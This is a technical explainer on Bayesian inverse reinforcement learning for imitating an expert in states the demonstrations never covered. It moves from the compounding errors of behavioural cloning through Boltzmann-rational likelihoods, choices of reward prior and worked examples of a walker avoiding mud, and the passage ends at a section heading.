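# Bayesian inference of reward functions from demonstrations, and its use for imitation in unseen states

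## Imitation learning and the states an expert never visits

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert instead of being programmed by hand. The expert is usually a person and the learner is often a robot, but the methods also apply to computer games and websites. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into two approaches. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions directly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the objective behind those actions, which the learner can then use for planning. Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of a single one.

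The choice between copying an expert's actions and inferring its reward function matters most in states the demonstrations don't cover. An expert who does a task well visits only a small part of the environment, and a learner will sooner or later reach a state the expert never visited, where it has no action to copy. If it has some idea of what the expert wanted, it can still make a plan, but how good the plan is depends on how much the demonstrations reveal about such states.

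### States, rewards and values

Suppose a walker stands at a fork and wants to reach a hut. One path crosses a muddy field and takes two steps, while the other follows a dry lane and takes four.

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define by five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the current situation, such as the walker being at the fork, in the muddy field, on the first, second or third stretch of lane, or at the hut. An action is something the walker can do in a state. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Here a step always succeeds, but on ice the same step might end in one of several places. "Markov" means that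 the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A reward function gives each state (or each pair of state and action) a number measuring how desirable it is. Let the hut have reward 10, the mud −3 and everything else 0, and let the walk end at the hut. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them.

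The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the two choices at the fork come out as follows:

Muddy path: 0.9 × (−3) + 0.9² × 10 = 5.40

Dry lane: 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56

These two numbers are optimal Q-values. The optimal Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. In general it satisfies

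Q\*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′),

where R is the reward function, P stands for the dynamics, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value, so this walker takes the lane. A less patient walker might not. With γ = 0.5 and the same rewards, the muddy path scores 1.0 and the lane about 0.63. Behaviour depends on the reward and the discount factor together, which is awkward for anyone who wants to read the reward off the behaviour.

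### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to demonstrations by supervised learning, without using rewards. Each state is an input, and the expert's action in that state is treated as the correct output. For a policy that outputs probabilities, training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which means making those actions as probable as possible under the policy, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes.

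The method is simple and has worked from early on. ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project, used a neural network with five hidden units to map small camera images to driving actions, and the system drove autonomously across North America. Osa and colleagues count it among the field's first successes.

Behavioral cloning assumes, like other supervised learning, that the examples it meets in use will resemble those in training. This is a weakness because a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road and so provides few examples of how to get back from the edge. If the cloned policy steers slightly wrong, the camera shows a view slightly unlike anything in the data, the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further. *Physical AI* describes the same problem in robots, where a misaligned grasp leads to observations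 that no demonstration contains.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let a task last T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let J be the expected total cost of a policy. Let ε be the probability that the clone errs, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then, in the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the theorem,

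J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

T appears twice as a factor because the clone has T opportunities to make its first mistake, and a mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where it may incur the full cost at every remaining step. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the clone's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by up to 10 on a task of 100 steps and by up to 40 on a task of 200 steps. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, these figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

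The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item but at test time must use its own previous output. By the formula they quote, a 1% error rate in training can lead to about 29 expected mistakes over 100 items.

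Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The learner runs its current policy, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error on states the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T, but if one mistake ruins the task, u can be as large as T and the bound grows with T² again. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still lists it as a standard method. It needs an expert who can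 label new states during training, so it cannot be used by a learner that has only old recordings.

The T² result was long the standard theoretical argument against cloning. Later work has weakened that argument in some settings and strengthened it in others. It is now weaker for discrete actions, such as chess moves or words. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra showed that a clone trained on the log-likelihood objective can in some settings avoid any penalty for the length of the task. This is consistent with the older theorem because Ross and Bagnell start from the average error per step, whereas Foster, Block and Misra measure how far the learner's distribution over whole trajectories is from the expert's, a distance that training on log-likelihood controls.

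Imitation is harder to guarantee when actions are continuous, such as the force a motor applies. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that both of the earlier results need the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. This is practically impossible with continuous actions. A learner that sees n noiseless samples of a gently varying function can estimate it to within about 1/n, but its estimate will practically never equal the true value.

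Small inaccuracies of this kind can grow exponentially, even in control problems that look harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems, in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, whether or not the expert is in control. They consider learning methods whose final policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and adds no noise that varies with the state. For every such method, they prove that some problem in the family makes the error in use at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's own states, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the factor 1.05^H is about 131.

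The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The learner has too little data to tell which system is real, and any policy that copies the expert well on the recorded states will destabilise one of the two.

Because the theorem concerns the final policy, it applies however the learner arrived at that policy, including by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), if the learner cannot interact further with the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the dynamics could avoid compounding errors by considering only policies that keep the system stable, though this might require heavy computation. Classical IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, takes the dynamics as known. So when a learner that infers rewards outperforms a clone, part of the reason may be that it had a model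 of the environment that the clone lacked.

Another way to reduce the problem in robotics is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before it observes the world again. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that this reduced the error on their hard example, and proved that plain cloning suffices if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual course. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow as 2^H and that chunking reduces this growth. A policy that predicts the expert's action from past states and recomputes at every step achieves exactly the same reduction, so committing to several actions at once cannot fully explain the improvement.

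None of this teaches a clone to recover from errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked what happens after an action error enters such a system. Replanning often stopped the deviation from growing but rarely made it shrink reliably, and the paper recommends training recovery explicitly. Cloning remains a credible method, however. *Physical AI* reports that training on human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not, and it attributes failures to gaps in the data, training choices and shifts between training and use rather than to supervised learning as such.

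### Inferring the goal instead

The alternative goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Russell proposed inferring the reward function from behaviour instead, partly to model humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify. Two years later, Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner receives an MDP without a reward function, along with an expert's policy or a set of demonstrations, and must find a reward function that explains them.

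In the walker example, suppose the learner knows that γ is 0.9, that the hut is worth 10 and that dry ground is worth nothing, and sees the walker take the lane. An optimal walker would do this only if the mud is worth −1.71 or less, so the learner finds out something about the mud without ever seeing the walker step in it. But −2 and −300 both fit. If the value of the hut is also unknown, a reward of zero everywhere fits too, since every path is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy and made it a central issue of their paper. They used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

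The learner may not need the true reward at all. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Arora and Doshi recommend evaluating a learner by comparing how much true reward its policy and the expert's would each collect. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is not very useful, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Their measure requires knowing the true reward, so it only works on test problems that a researcher has built.

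Bayesian IRL deals with degeneracy by keeping every candidate reward function and assigning it a probability. The prior is a candidate's probability before the learner sees any demonstrations, for example 0.5 that the walker minds mud and 0.5 that the walker does not. The likelihood is the probability of the demonstrated actions if that candidate were true, say 0.9 for taking the lane if the walker minds mud and 0.2 if not. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. After the walker takes the lane, the posterior probability of minding mud is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

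In practice, the likelihood comes from the optimal Q-values, on the assumption that the more valuable an action is, the more likely an expert is to take it.

### What "unseen" can mean

When researchers say that a learner generalises to unseen situations, they can mean at least four different things, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

The simplest kind of unseen state is an unvisited state, which belongs to the same environment but appears in no demonstration. The muddy field is an example for the walker who always takes the lane. The dynamics are the same, and the learner may know how to enter and leave the field, but it has no record of the expert acting there. Unvisited states also differ in how available they were to the expert, who could have entered the field and chose not to, but may never have had a valley on the far side of the hill as a serious option.

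Arora and Doshi's definition of generalisation includes starting the task from a new point, as well as extrapolating to unobserved states and actions. Some new starting points are much harder than others. A clone should cope when the walker starts halfway along the lane, since it meets only states that the demonstrations cover. But a walker who starts in the middle of the mud is immediately in an unvisited state. A reported success from "new starting points" therefore means little unless we know whether the demonstrations passed through them.

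When the dynamics change, the states may all be familiar, but the actions lead somewhere else. Suppose the lane floods, so that each step along it has a half chance of leaving the walker in place. The lane's value at the fork falls from 6.56 to about 4.93. For a walker who values mud at −3, the muddy path still scores 5.40, so the walker should now cross the field. A cloned policy would still take the lane. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue for learning rewards because even a small change in transition noise can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. However, the learner must know the new dynamics and have a precise enough estimate of the reward. In the flooded case, the right choice depends on whether mud is worth more or less than about −3.5, and the original demonstrations showed only that it is worth −1.71 or less. A more cautious learner can stop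 in time. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops this approach for arbitrary changes in the dynamics, with a learner that follows a stopping rule as it moves.

Arora and Doshi expect that a learned reward function will probably just need extending to new states. The extension often relies on features, which are measurable properties of a state such as its slope or wetness. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then weights learned on one hillside give a reward for every other hillside. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward function for footsteps from expert demonstrations, which let its footstep planning carry over to different terrains. New terrain is still a mixture of familiar properties. The hardest case is a kind of object that no demonstration involved, such as a bull in the field. If no option that the expert faced had a bull in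 it, the demonstrations give no information about the weight on bulls, and the learner's value for that weight comes from its prior or from a resemblance that its designer built in.

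## Deriving a posterior over rewards from demonstrations

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the model that most later work on Bayesian IRL uses. It motivates the model with an environment of four states, s0 to s3, in which the expert's best action is always a1. Taking a1 in s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, to s2 with probability 0.3 and to s3 with probability 0.3. All other transitions are deterministic. The expert keeps trying to return to s1. A high reward at s1 would explain this, but so would a high reward at s2 or s3, because taking a1 in s1 can lead to either.

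An algorithm that returns a single reward function has to pick one of the three. This does no harm as long as the environment stays the same and all three make the same actions optimal. But if a direct path to s2 opened up, a learner that had picked s2 would take it, while one that had picked s1 or s3 would ignore it. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep all three and assign each a probability.

### The model step by step

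The model assumes that the reward function R is drawn from a prior distribution P(R), which the learner knows. The expert knows R and tries to maximize total discounted reward. This rules out, for example, an expert who sometimes acts at random to explore.

Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert's policy is stationary. The expert follows the same rule on every visit to a state, whatever the time and whatever happened before. Given R, each choice then depends only on the state in which the expert makes it, so the probabilities of the choices multiply. For demonstrations D that consist of the pairs (s₁, a₁) to (s_k, a_k),

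P(D | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R).

The order of the pairs does not affect this product, and the pairs need not form a complete path. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the method's ability to use partial demonstrations, and even unconnected state-action pairs, as an advantage.

The choices are independent only for someone who knows R. A learner who doesn't know R can use one choice to predict the next, which is why it can learn from the demonstrations.

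Next comes the probability of a single choice. Ramachandran and Amir make it depend exponentially on the action's optimal Q-value. In the notation of later papers,

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, b; R)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. This is the assumption of Boltzmann rationality, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. With two actions and β = 1, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time if its Q-value is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

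Ramachandran and Amir justify the exponential by saying that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with. They did not derive it from data about experts. Their model is also odd in that the expert may err now but values each action as if it would never err again. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses a related model that avoids this by replacing the maximum in the formula for Q-values with a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials.

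*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists other models of the expert, including one who behaves rationally except for rare deviations and models of systematic human irrationality. Each option changes only the likelihood in the derivation, but a wrong choice can mislead the learner.

The last step is Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

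The denominator P(D) is the average of P(D | R) over the prior. With a short list of candidate reward functions, this is a sum. With continuous rewards, it is an integral that usually cannot be computed exactly, so practical methods draw samples from the posterior or approximate it with a simpler distribution.

### Which terms cancel

A demonstration records where the expert went as well as what it did. Its full probability therefore includes the chance of the starting state and the chance of every transition:

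P(D | R) = P(s₁) × Π P(a_t | s_t, R) × Π P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the starting and transition terms cancel out of the posterior. Neither depends on R, so they multiply the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule by the same number. If the expert slipped on ice and the chance of slipping was 0.2, the likelihood of every candidate reward includes a factor of 0.2, which doesn't affect how the candidates compare.

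The dynamics still affect the posterior through the Q-values, because the value of an action depends on where it leads. The cancellation also requires the dynamics to be fixed. If the learner also infers the dynamics, each recorded transition is evidence about them, and so indirectly about the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues treat the dynamics as fixed in their main derivation and add joint inference of rewards and dynamics as an extension.

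The sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula does not cancel when candidate rewards are compared, because it contains the Q-value of every available action, and those values depend on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) obscure this by writing the likelihood as (1/Z) exp(β Σ Q\*) and calling Z the normalising constant, although it is constant only for a given R. When they prove that their sampling algorithm converges quickly, they drop the normalising constant and use only the exponential. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis take the 2007 posterior to contain only the exponential, and they call this "ad hoc choice" probably the weakest point of the approach. They write out the sum in their own paper, as do Brown and Niekum, and Choi and Kim (2011) in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

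Raising the reward of any state can raise Q-values but never lower them. Without the sum over actions in the denominator, the likelihood is therefore highest when every state has the maximum reward allowed, whatever the expert did. With the sum, adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator are multiplied by the same factor. The likelihood then depends on how the expert's action compares with the other actions available in that state.

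### A worked example

Suppose a walker at a fork can take a short route, which enters mud and then reaches the goal, or a long route, which crosses three dry tiles and then reaches the goal. The goal is worth 10, each dry tile is worth 0 and the mud has an unknown reward m. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and let each tile's reward count from the step that enters it. (The example of the hut discounted every reward once more. Doing so here would multiply both Q-values by 0.9, with the same effect as lowering β to 0.9.)

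Short route: m + 0.9 × 10 = m + 9

Long route: 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

Let m be 0, −2 or −5, each with prior probability 1/3. If m = −2, for instance, the Q-values are 7 and 7.29, and the walker takes the long route with probability

exp(7.29) / (exp(7.29) + exp(7)) = 0.572.

If the learner sees the walker take the long route once, the posterior probability of m = −2 is 0.572 / (0.153 + 0.572 + 0.964) ≈ 0.34. This is the likelihood for m = −2 divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, since the equal priors cancel.

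| Reward for mud (m) | Q-value of short route | Probability of long route | Posterior after one long walk | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 0.153 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| −2 | 7 | 0.572 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| −5 | 4 | 0.964 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Mean of m | | | −3.53 | −4.14 | −4.47 |

Before any demonstration, the mean of m is −2.33. The first long walk lowers it by 1.20, the second by 0.61 and the third by 0.33. Each walk lowers the mean by less than the one before because the learner had assigned it a higher probability, 56% for the first and 76% for the second.

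The example also shows why the likelihood needs the normalising sum. The long route has a Q-value of 7.29 whatever the reward for crossing the mud. Without the sum, all three candidates would have the same likelihood, exp(7.29), and the learner's posterior would equal its prior even after it had watched the walker avoid the mud a thousand times. All the information about the mud comes from the Q-value of the rejected route, which enters the likelihood only through the sum.

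The learner would infer less from a perfectly rational walker. The threshold for m is −1.71, as in the hut example, so one long walk would rule out 0 and leave −2 and −5 equally likely, and seeing more long walks would not change that. In the table, the learner can distinguish −2 from −5 because it assumes the walker sometimes makes mistakes. A walker who only slightly prefers the long route should often take the short one, so a walker who never does probably has a strong preference. If the learner instead sees four long walks and three short ones, the posterior probability of −2 is about 96%.

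How much a single walk reveals therefore depends on β. At β = 0.1 the walker chooses almost at random, and one long walk moves the mean of m only from −2.33 to −2.54. At β = 10 one long walk nearly rules out m = 0 but leaves m = −2 and m = −5 with probabilities of 49% and 51%. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a fixed parameter, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the likelihood should be conditional on it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers, as a prior for β and infer it together with the reward. This works only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards, as the goal's value of 10 does here, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probability of every choice the same.

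Finally, however many demonstrations the learner sees, the posterior gives zero probability to any reward the prior rules out. If the mud is really worth −10, the learner will become more and more certain of −5, the closest value on its list. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) note in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that the need for a correct prior is an often-mentioned limitation of Bayesian methods in reinforcement learning generally.

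### Ways to represent a reward function

The example has one unknown number. In a real problem the designer must choose which numbers describe the reward function, and this choice determines which states share information.

Ramachandran and Amir represent the reward with one number per state. They leave out actions to avoid overfitting and because demonstrations typically reveal little about the value of an action in itself. Choi and Kim use a separate number for every state-action pair. Both representations can express any reward function of their kind, but the number of unknowns grows with the size of the environment, and by themselves they don't relate the reward in one state to the reward in another.

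Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s), leaves fewer unknowns than giving each state its own reward. The φ are the features and the w are their unknown weights. One of Choi and Kim's test environments is a grid of 576 cells divided into 36 square blocks, and each feature marks one block. The learner has to infer 36 weights instead of 576 rewards, and anything it learns about one cell applies to the 15 others in the block.

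Brown and Niekum also require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. Rescaling the rewards also rescales any loss measured in units of reward, so a bound on such losses would be meaningless without a fixed scale. Every reward function except the one that is zero everywhere can be rescaled to meet this requirement.

Brown and Niekum point out that a weighted sum of features can still express a complicated reward, because the features themselves can be complicated functions of the state, but someone has to supply those features. Levine and colleagues built a test environment where a weighted sum of simple features is not enough. Coloured objects lie on a grid, and the features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of the first colour and within two of the second, a negative reward if it meets only the first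 condition, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the distances can represent this reward, because the effect of being close to the second colour depends on the distance to the first.

They used a Gaussian process instead. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel determines how strongly the rewards of two states are correlated, given their feature vectors x and x′. Theirs is, apart from a small correction for noise,

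k(x, x′) = c exp(−½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Here c is the overall variance and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. States that agree on all the relevant features have similar rewards, and a feature with λᵢ close to zero has no influence. The method learns the λᵢ from the demonstrations and can then predict the reward of any new state with measurable features. It returns only the most probable fit, not a full posterior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) stays closer to the Bayesian scheme. It places a Gaussian prior on the rewards for each action, represents the expert's behaviour as a graph of preferences and combines the two with Bayes' rule.

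Neural networks make it possible to work with inputs such as images. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal Q-value, together with a list of numbers that a kernel uses to compute correlations with other pairs. Their learner represents the Q-values directly and obtains the rewards by rearranging the equation that defines them:

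R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′).

In a discounted MDP, each expected reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, so a distribution over one determines a distribution over the other. Computing rewards from Q-values takes a single step, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem. At the fork, for example, the short route has a Q-value of m + 9 and the next move, onto the goal, has a Q-value of 10, so the reward for entering the mud is m + 9 − 0.9 × 10 = m. The method was the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels.

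Bajgar and colleagues say "expected" reward because the expert's choices depend only on the reward's expected value. Mud that reduces the walker's reward by 2 every time and mud that reduces it by 4 half the time lead to the same behaviour in this model, so no demonstration can distinguish them.

### The assumptions behind each prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest that, when nothing else is known, the rewards of different states should be independent draws from the same distribution. They offer several distributions for different kinds of problem.

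A uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax on each state's reward treats every value in that range as equally plausible, but over many states it is a strong assumption. In an environment with 100 states, it implies that about 50 are distinctly good or bad, with rewards larger in magnitude than half of Rmax. A uniform prior on feature weights also doesn't produce a uniform prior on rewards. If a state's reward is the sum of two feature weights, which are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the reward is more likely to be near 0 than near 2 or −2.

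Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero for the many real problems in which most states have negligible rewards. The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) and the Laplace density to exp(−|r|/2σ), where σ sets the spread. Because the Gaussian squares the reward, it penalises large rewards much more heavily. For example, one reward function over ten states might have a single reward of 10 and zeros elsewhere, while another has a reward of 1 in every state. The Laplace prior gives both the same density because their absolute values each add up to 10. The Gaussian prior gives the second a much higher density because its squares add up to 10, compared with 100 for the first. The Laplace prior is therefore the better choice when a designer expects a few important states and many irrelevant ones.

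For planning problems with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta distribution, whose density is highest at the two ends of the range. The version they print is symmetric between 0 and Rmax, with about 20% of the probability in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20% in the highest tenth. This suits an environment where states are either good or worthless, but it implies as many good states as worthless ones. They describe the typical planning problem as having only a few states with high rewards, which an asymmetric Beta distribution would match better.

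All of these priors treat states as unrelated. The Ising prior, which takes its form from a model of magnetism, does not. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Neighbours often have similar rewards. Once the agent is picking up the treasure, for example, it makes no difference whether the door is locked. The prior is

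P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. With the signs as printed, a negative J makes neighbours likely to have similar rewards, and a positive H makes low rewards more likely overall.

Ramachandran and Amir generated dungeon games with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and measured how far the rewards inferred under each prior were from the true ones. The Ising prior did significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors, which shows that a prior linking states can help when the states are in fact linked, as they were in these games.

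A prior can also allow for differences between experts. If demonstrations come from people who want different things, a single reward function will be an average that fits none of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) combines Boltzmann rationality with a Dirichlet process prior, which leaves the number of different reward functions open. Each demonstration either joins an existing group, with a probability that grows with the group's size, or starts a new group whose feature weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

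In the first test, the method correctly sorted all 20 simulated paths from two types of expert on a grid of coloured objects. With three types, it found the right number of groups but often put paths in the wrong one, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One type was supposed to seek out blue objects, but the grid happened to contain none, so those experts only avoided red. On another grid with all the relevant colours, the method scored 0.48 because the paths of different types still overlapped. Differences in experts' reward functions do not help a learner tell them apart if the experts behave similarly.

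### Older algorithms as special cases

Some older methods in effect select one point from a Bayesian posterior. Ramachandran and Amir state that if the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, the algorithm in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. They give no proof, but the prior accounts for the algorithm's penalty on large rewards. The most probable reward function maximises the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, and for a Laplace prior the second term is a negative constant times the sum of the absolute rewards. Ng and Russell's algorithm subtracts a penalty of this form, which they introduced to favour simple reward functions.

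Choi and Kim extended this idea to other algorithms by allowing different measures of how well a reward function fits the demonstrations. Ng and Russell's other algorithm, which works from recorded paths instead of a complete policy, then corresponds to a uniform prior, with fit measured as the expert's estimated value minus the best value achievable under the candidate reward. Maximum-entropy IRL, which makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, also corresponds to a uniform prior. A version of maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the expert's policy better than all others by a margin, corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

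When there are few demonstrations, these hidden priors can determine which reward is most probable. With equal priors at the fork, the most probable value of m after one long walk is −5. Under a Laplace prior with σ = 1, restricted to the same three values, it is −2, with a posterior probability of 48%. With the Laplace prior, −5 overtakes −2 only after the third long walk, when its probability is 50% and that of −2 is 47%. An algorithm that returns only the most probable reward would then return −5 without showing that −2 was nearly as likely.

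## Why the posterior can guide action in unvisited states

A learner that has inferred a reward function can plan for states where it has no action to copy. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives this as the reason inverse reinforcement learning can generalise beyond the demonstrations. But if the demonstrations haven't changed the learner's estimate of the rewards that matter in a new state, it is planning with its prior.

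### How evidence reaches a state the expert never entered

In the earlier example, three long walks lowered the mean reward for mud from −2.33 to −4.47, even though the walker never stepped in it, because the learner used planning to calculate the value of the rejected route. More generally, a demonstrated choice is evidence about any state whose reward affects the Q-value of an available action, whether or not the expert visited it.

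This inference requires the dynamics, since the learner must know that the short route leads into the mud. In their paper on Q-based variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues discuss an earlier Bayesian method, AVRIL, which originally used only the recorded transitions and updated rewards only for states in the demonstrations. They think this largely gives up a crucial advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over behavioural cloning. For a fair comparison with their own method, they built a version of AVRIL that links rewards to Q-values in every state.

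Discounting weakens the evidence about distant places. Suppose a third path at the fork crosses some dry tiles and ends at a viewpoint of unknown reward. With three dry tiles, a viewpoint worth 20 gives the path a Q-value of 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58, twice that of the long route, so a walker who ignores the path almost certainly doesn't value the viewpoint that highly. With thirty, the Q-value is only 0.85, and the walker would ignore the path even if the viewpoint were worth 20. Ignoring the path is also evidence only against high rewards. Even with three tiles, a viewpoint worth 0 and one worth −20 would lead to almost exactly the same choices, so the learner can't tell whether the viewpoint is dull or dangerous.

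Planning alone gives the learner information about the patch of mud that the walker avoided. To apply it to another patch, the learner needs a reward function in which the two patches share a parameter. If every tile has its own reward and the priors are independent, a second patch that was never an option for the walker keeps its prior mean of −2.33 even after a thousand long walks. If one number m describes all mud, the whole posterior for m applies to the second patch too.

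But the sharing assumption can be wrong. If the second patch is a deep bog and the features describe both patches as "mud", the learner will apply its estimate to the bog with the same confidence as to the first patch.

### Where the posterior equals the prior

Suppose the walker's region also contains gravel, but no route from the fork leads to it. Let g be the reward for gravel, and let the prior treat m and g as independent. Every value of g gives the demonstrated choices the same probability, so P(D | m, g) = P(D | m), and Bayes' rule gives

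P(m, g | D) = P(D | m) P(m) P(g) / P(D) = P(m | D) P(g).

Summing over m leaves P(g | D) = P(g). If the prior gives gravel a reward of −4 or 0 with equal probability, those probabilities will still be equal after any number of walks. The posterior mean will be −2, which looks like any other estimate but comes entirely from the designer's prior.

A correlated prior changes this. Suppose the designer thinks that people who hate mud tend to hate gravel too, and sets the probability of g = −4 at 0.9 if m = −5 and at 0.3 otherwise. The prior probability of g = −4 is still 50%, but the posterior probability after three long walks is 79%. The walks are evidence about mud, but the link between mud and gravel is the designer's guess, and no number of walks at this fork can test it.

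*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a reward function written by hand. In its example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, forgets that lava exists, and so leaves the weight on lava at zero. Any other weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the robot should treat the zero as uninformative and remain uncertain about lava.

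A method that returns a single reward function hides this uncertainty. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021), a person steered a simulated robot in an area with asphalt and grass but no mud. Maximum-entropy IRL learned a weight of −0.30 for grass but left the weight for mud at its starting value of 0, because the demonstrations contained no information about mud. The robot therefore preferred mud to grass.

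Their Bayesian method allowed each weight to be −2, −1, 0 or 1. It left almost no uncertainty about asphalt's weight, but its distribution for mud stayed close to uniform, with an entropy of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is uniform. With a uniform prior, the method gave mud a weight of −0.69, lower than any other terrain's. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to a cautious rule that assigns the lowest permitted value to very uncertain terrain. But in this experiment the rule applied only at an entropy of 0.99 or above, so −0.69 is just the posterior mean. The four permitted values average −0.5, so most of mud's negative weight came from the range the robot's designers had picked.

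### Planning on the mean reward

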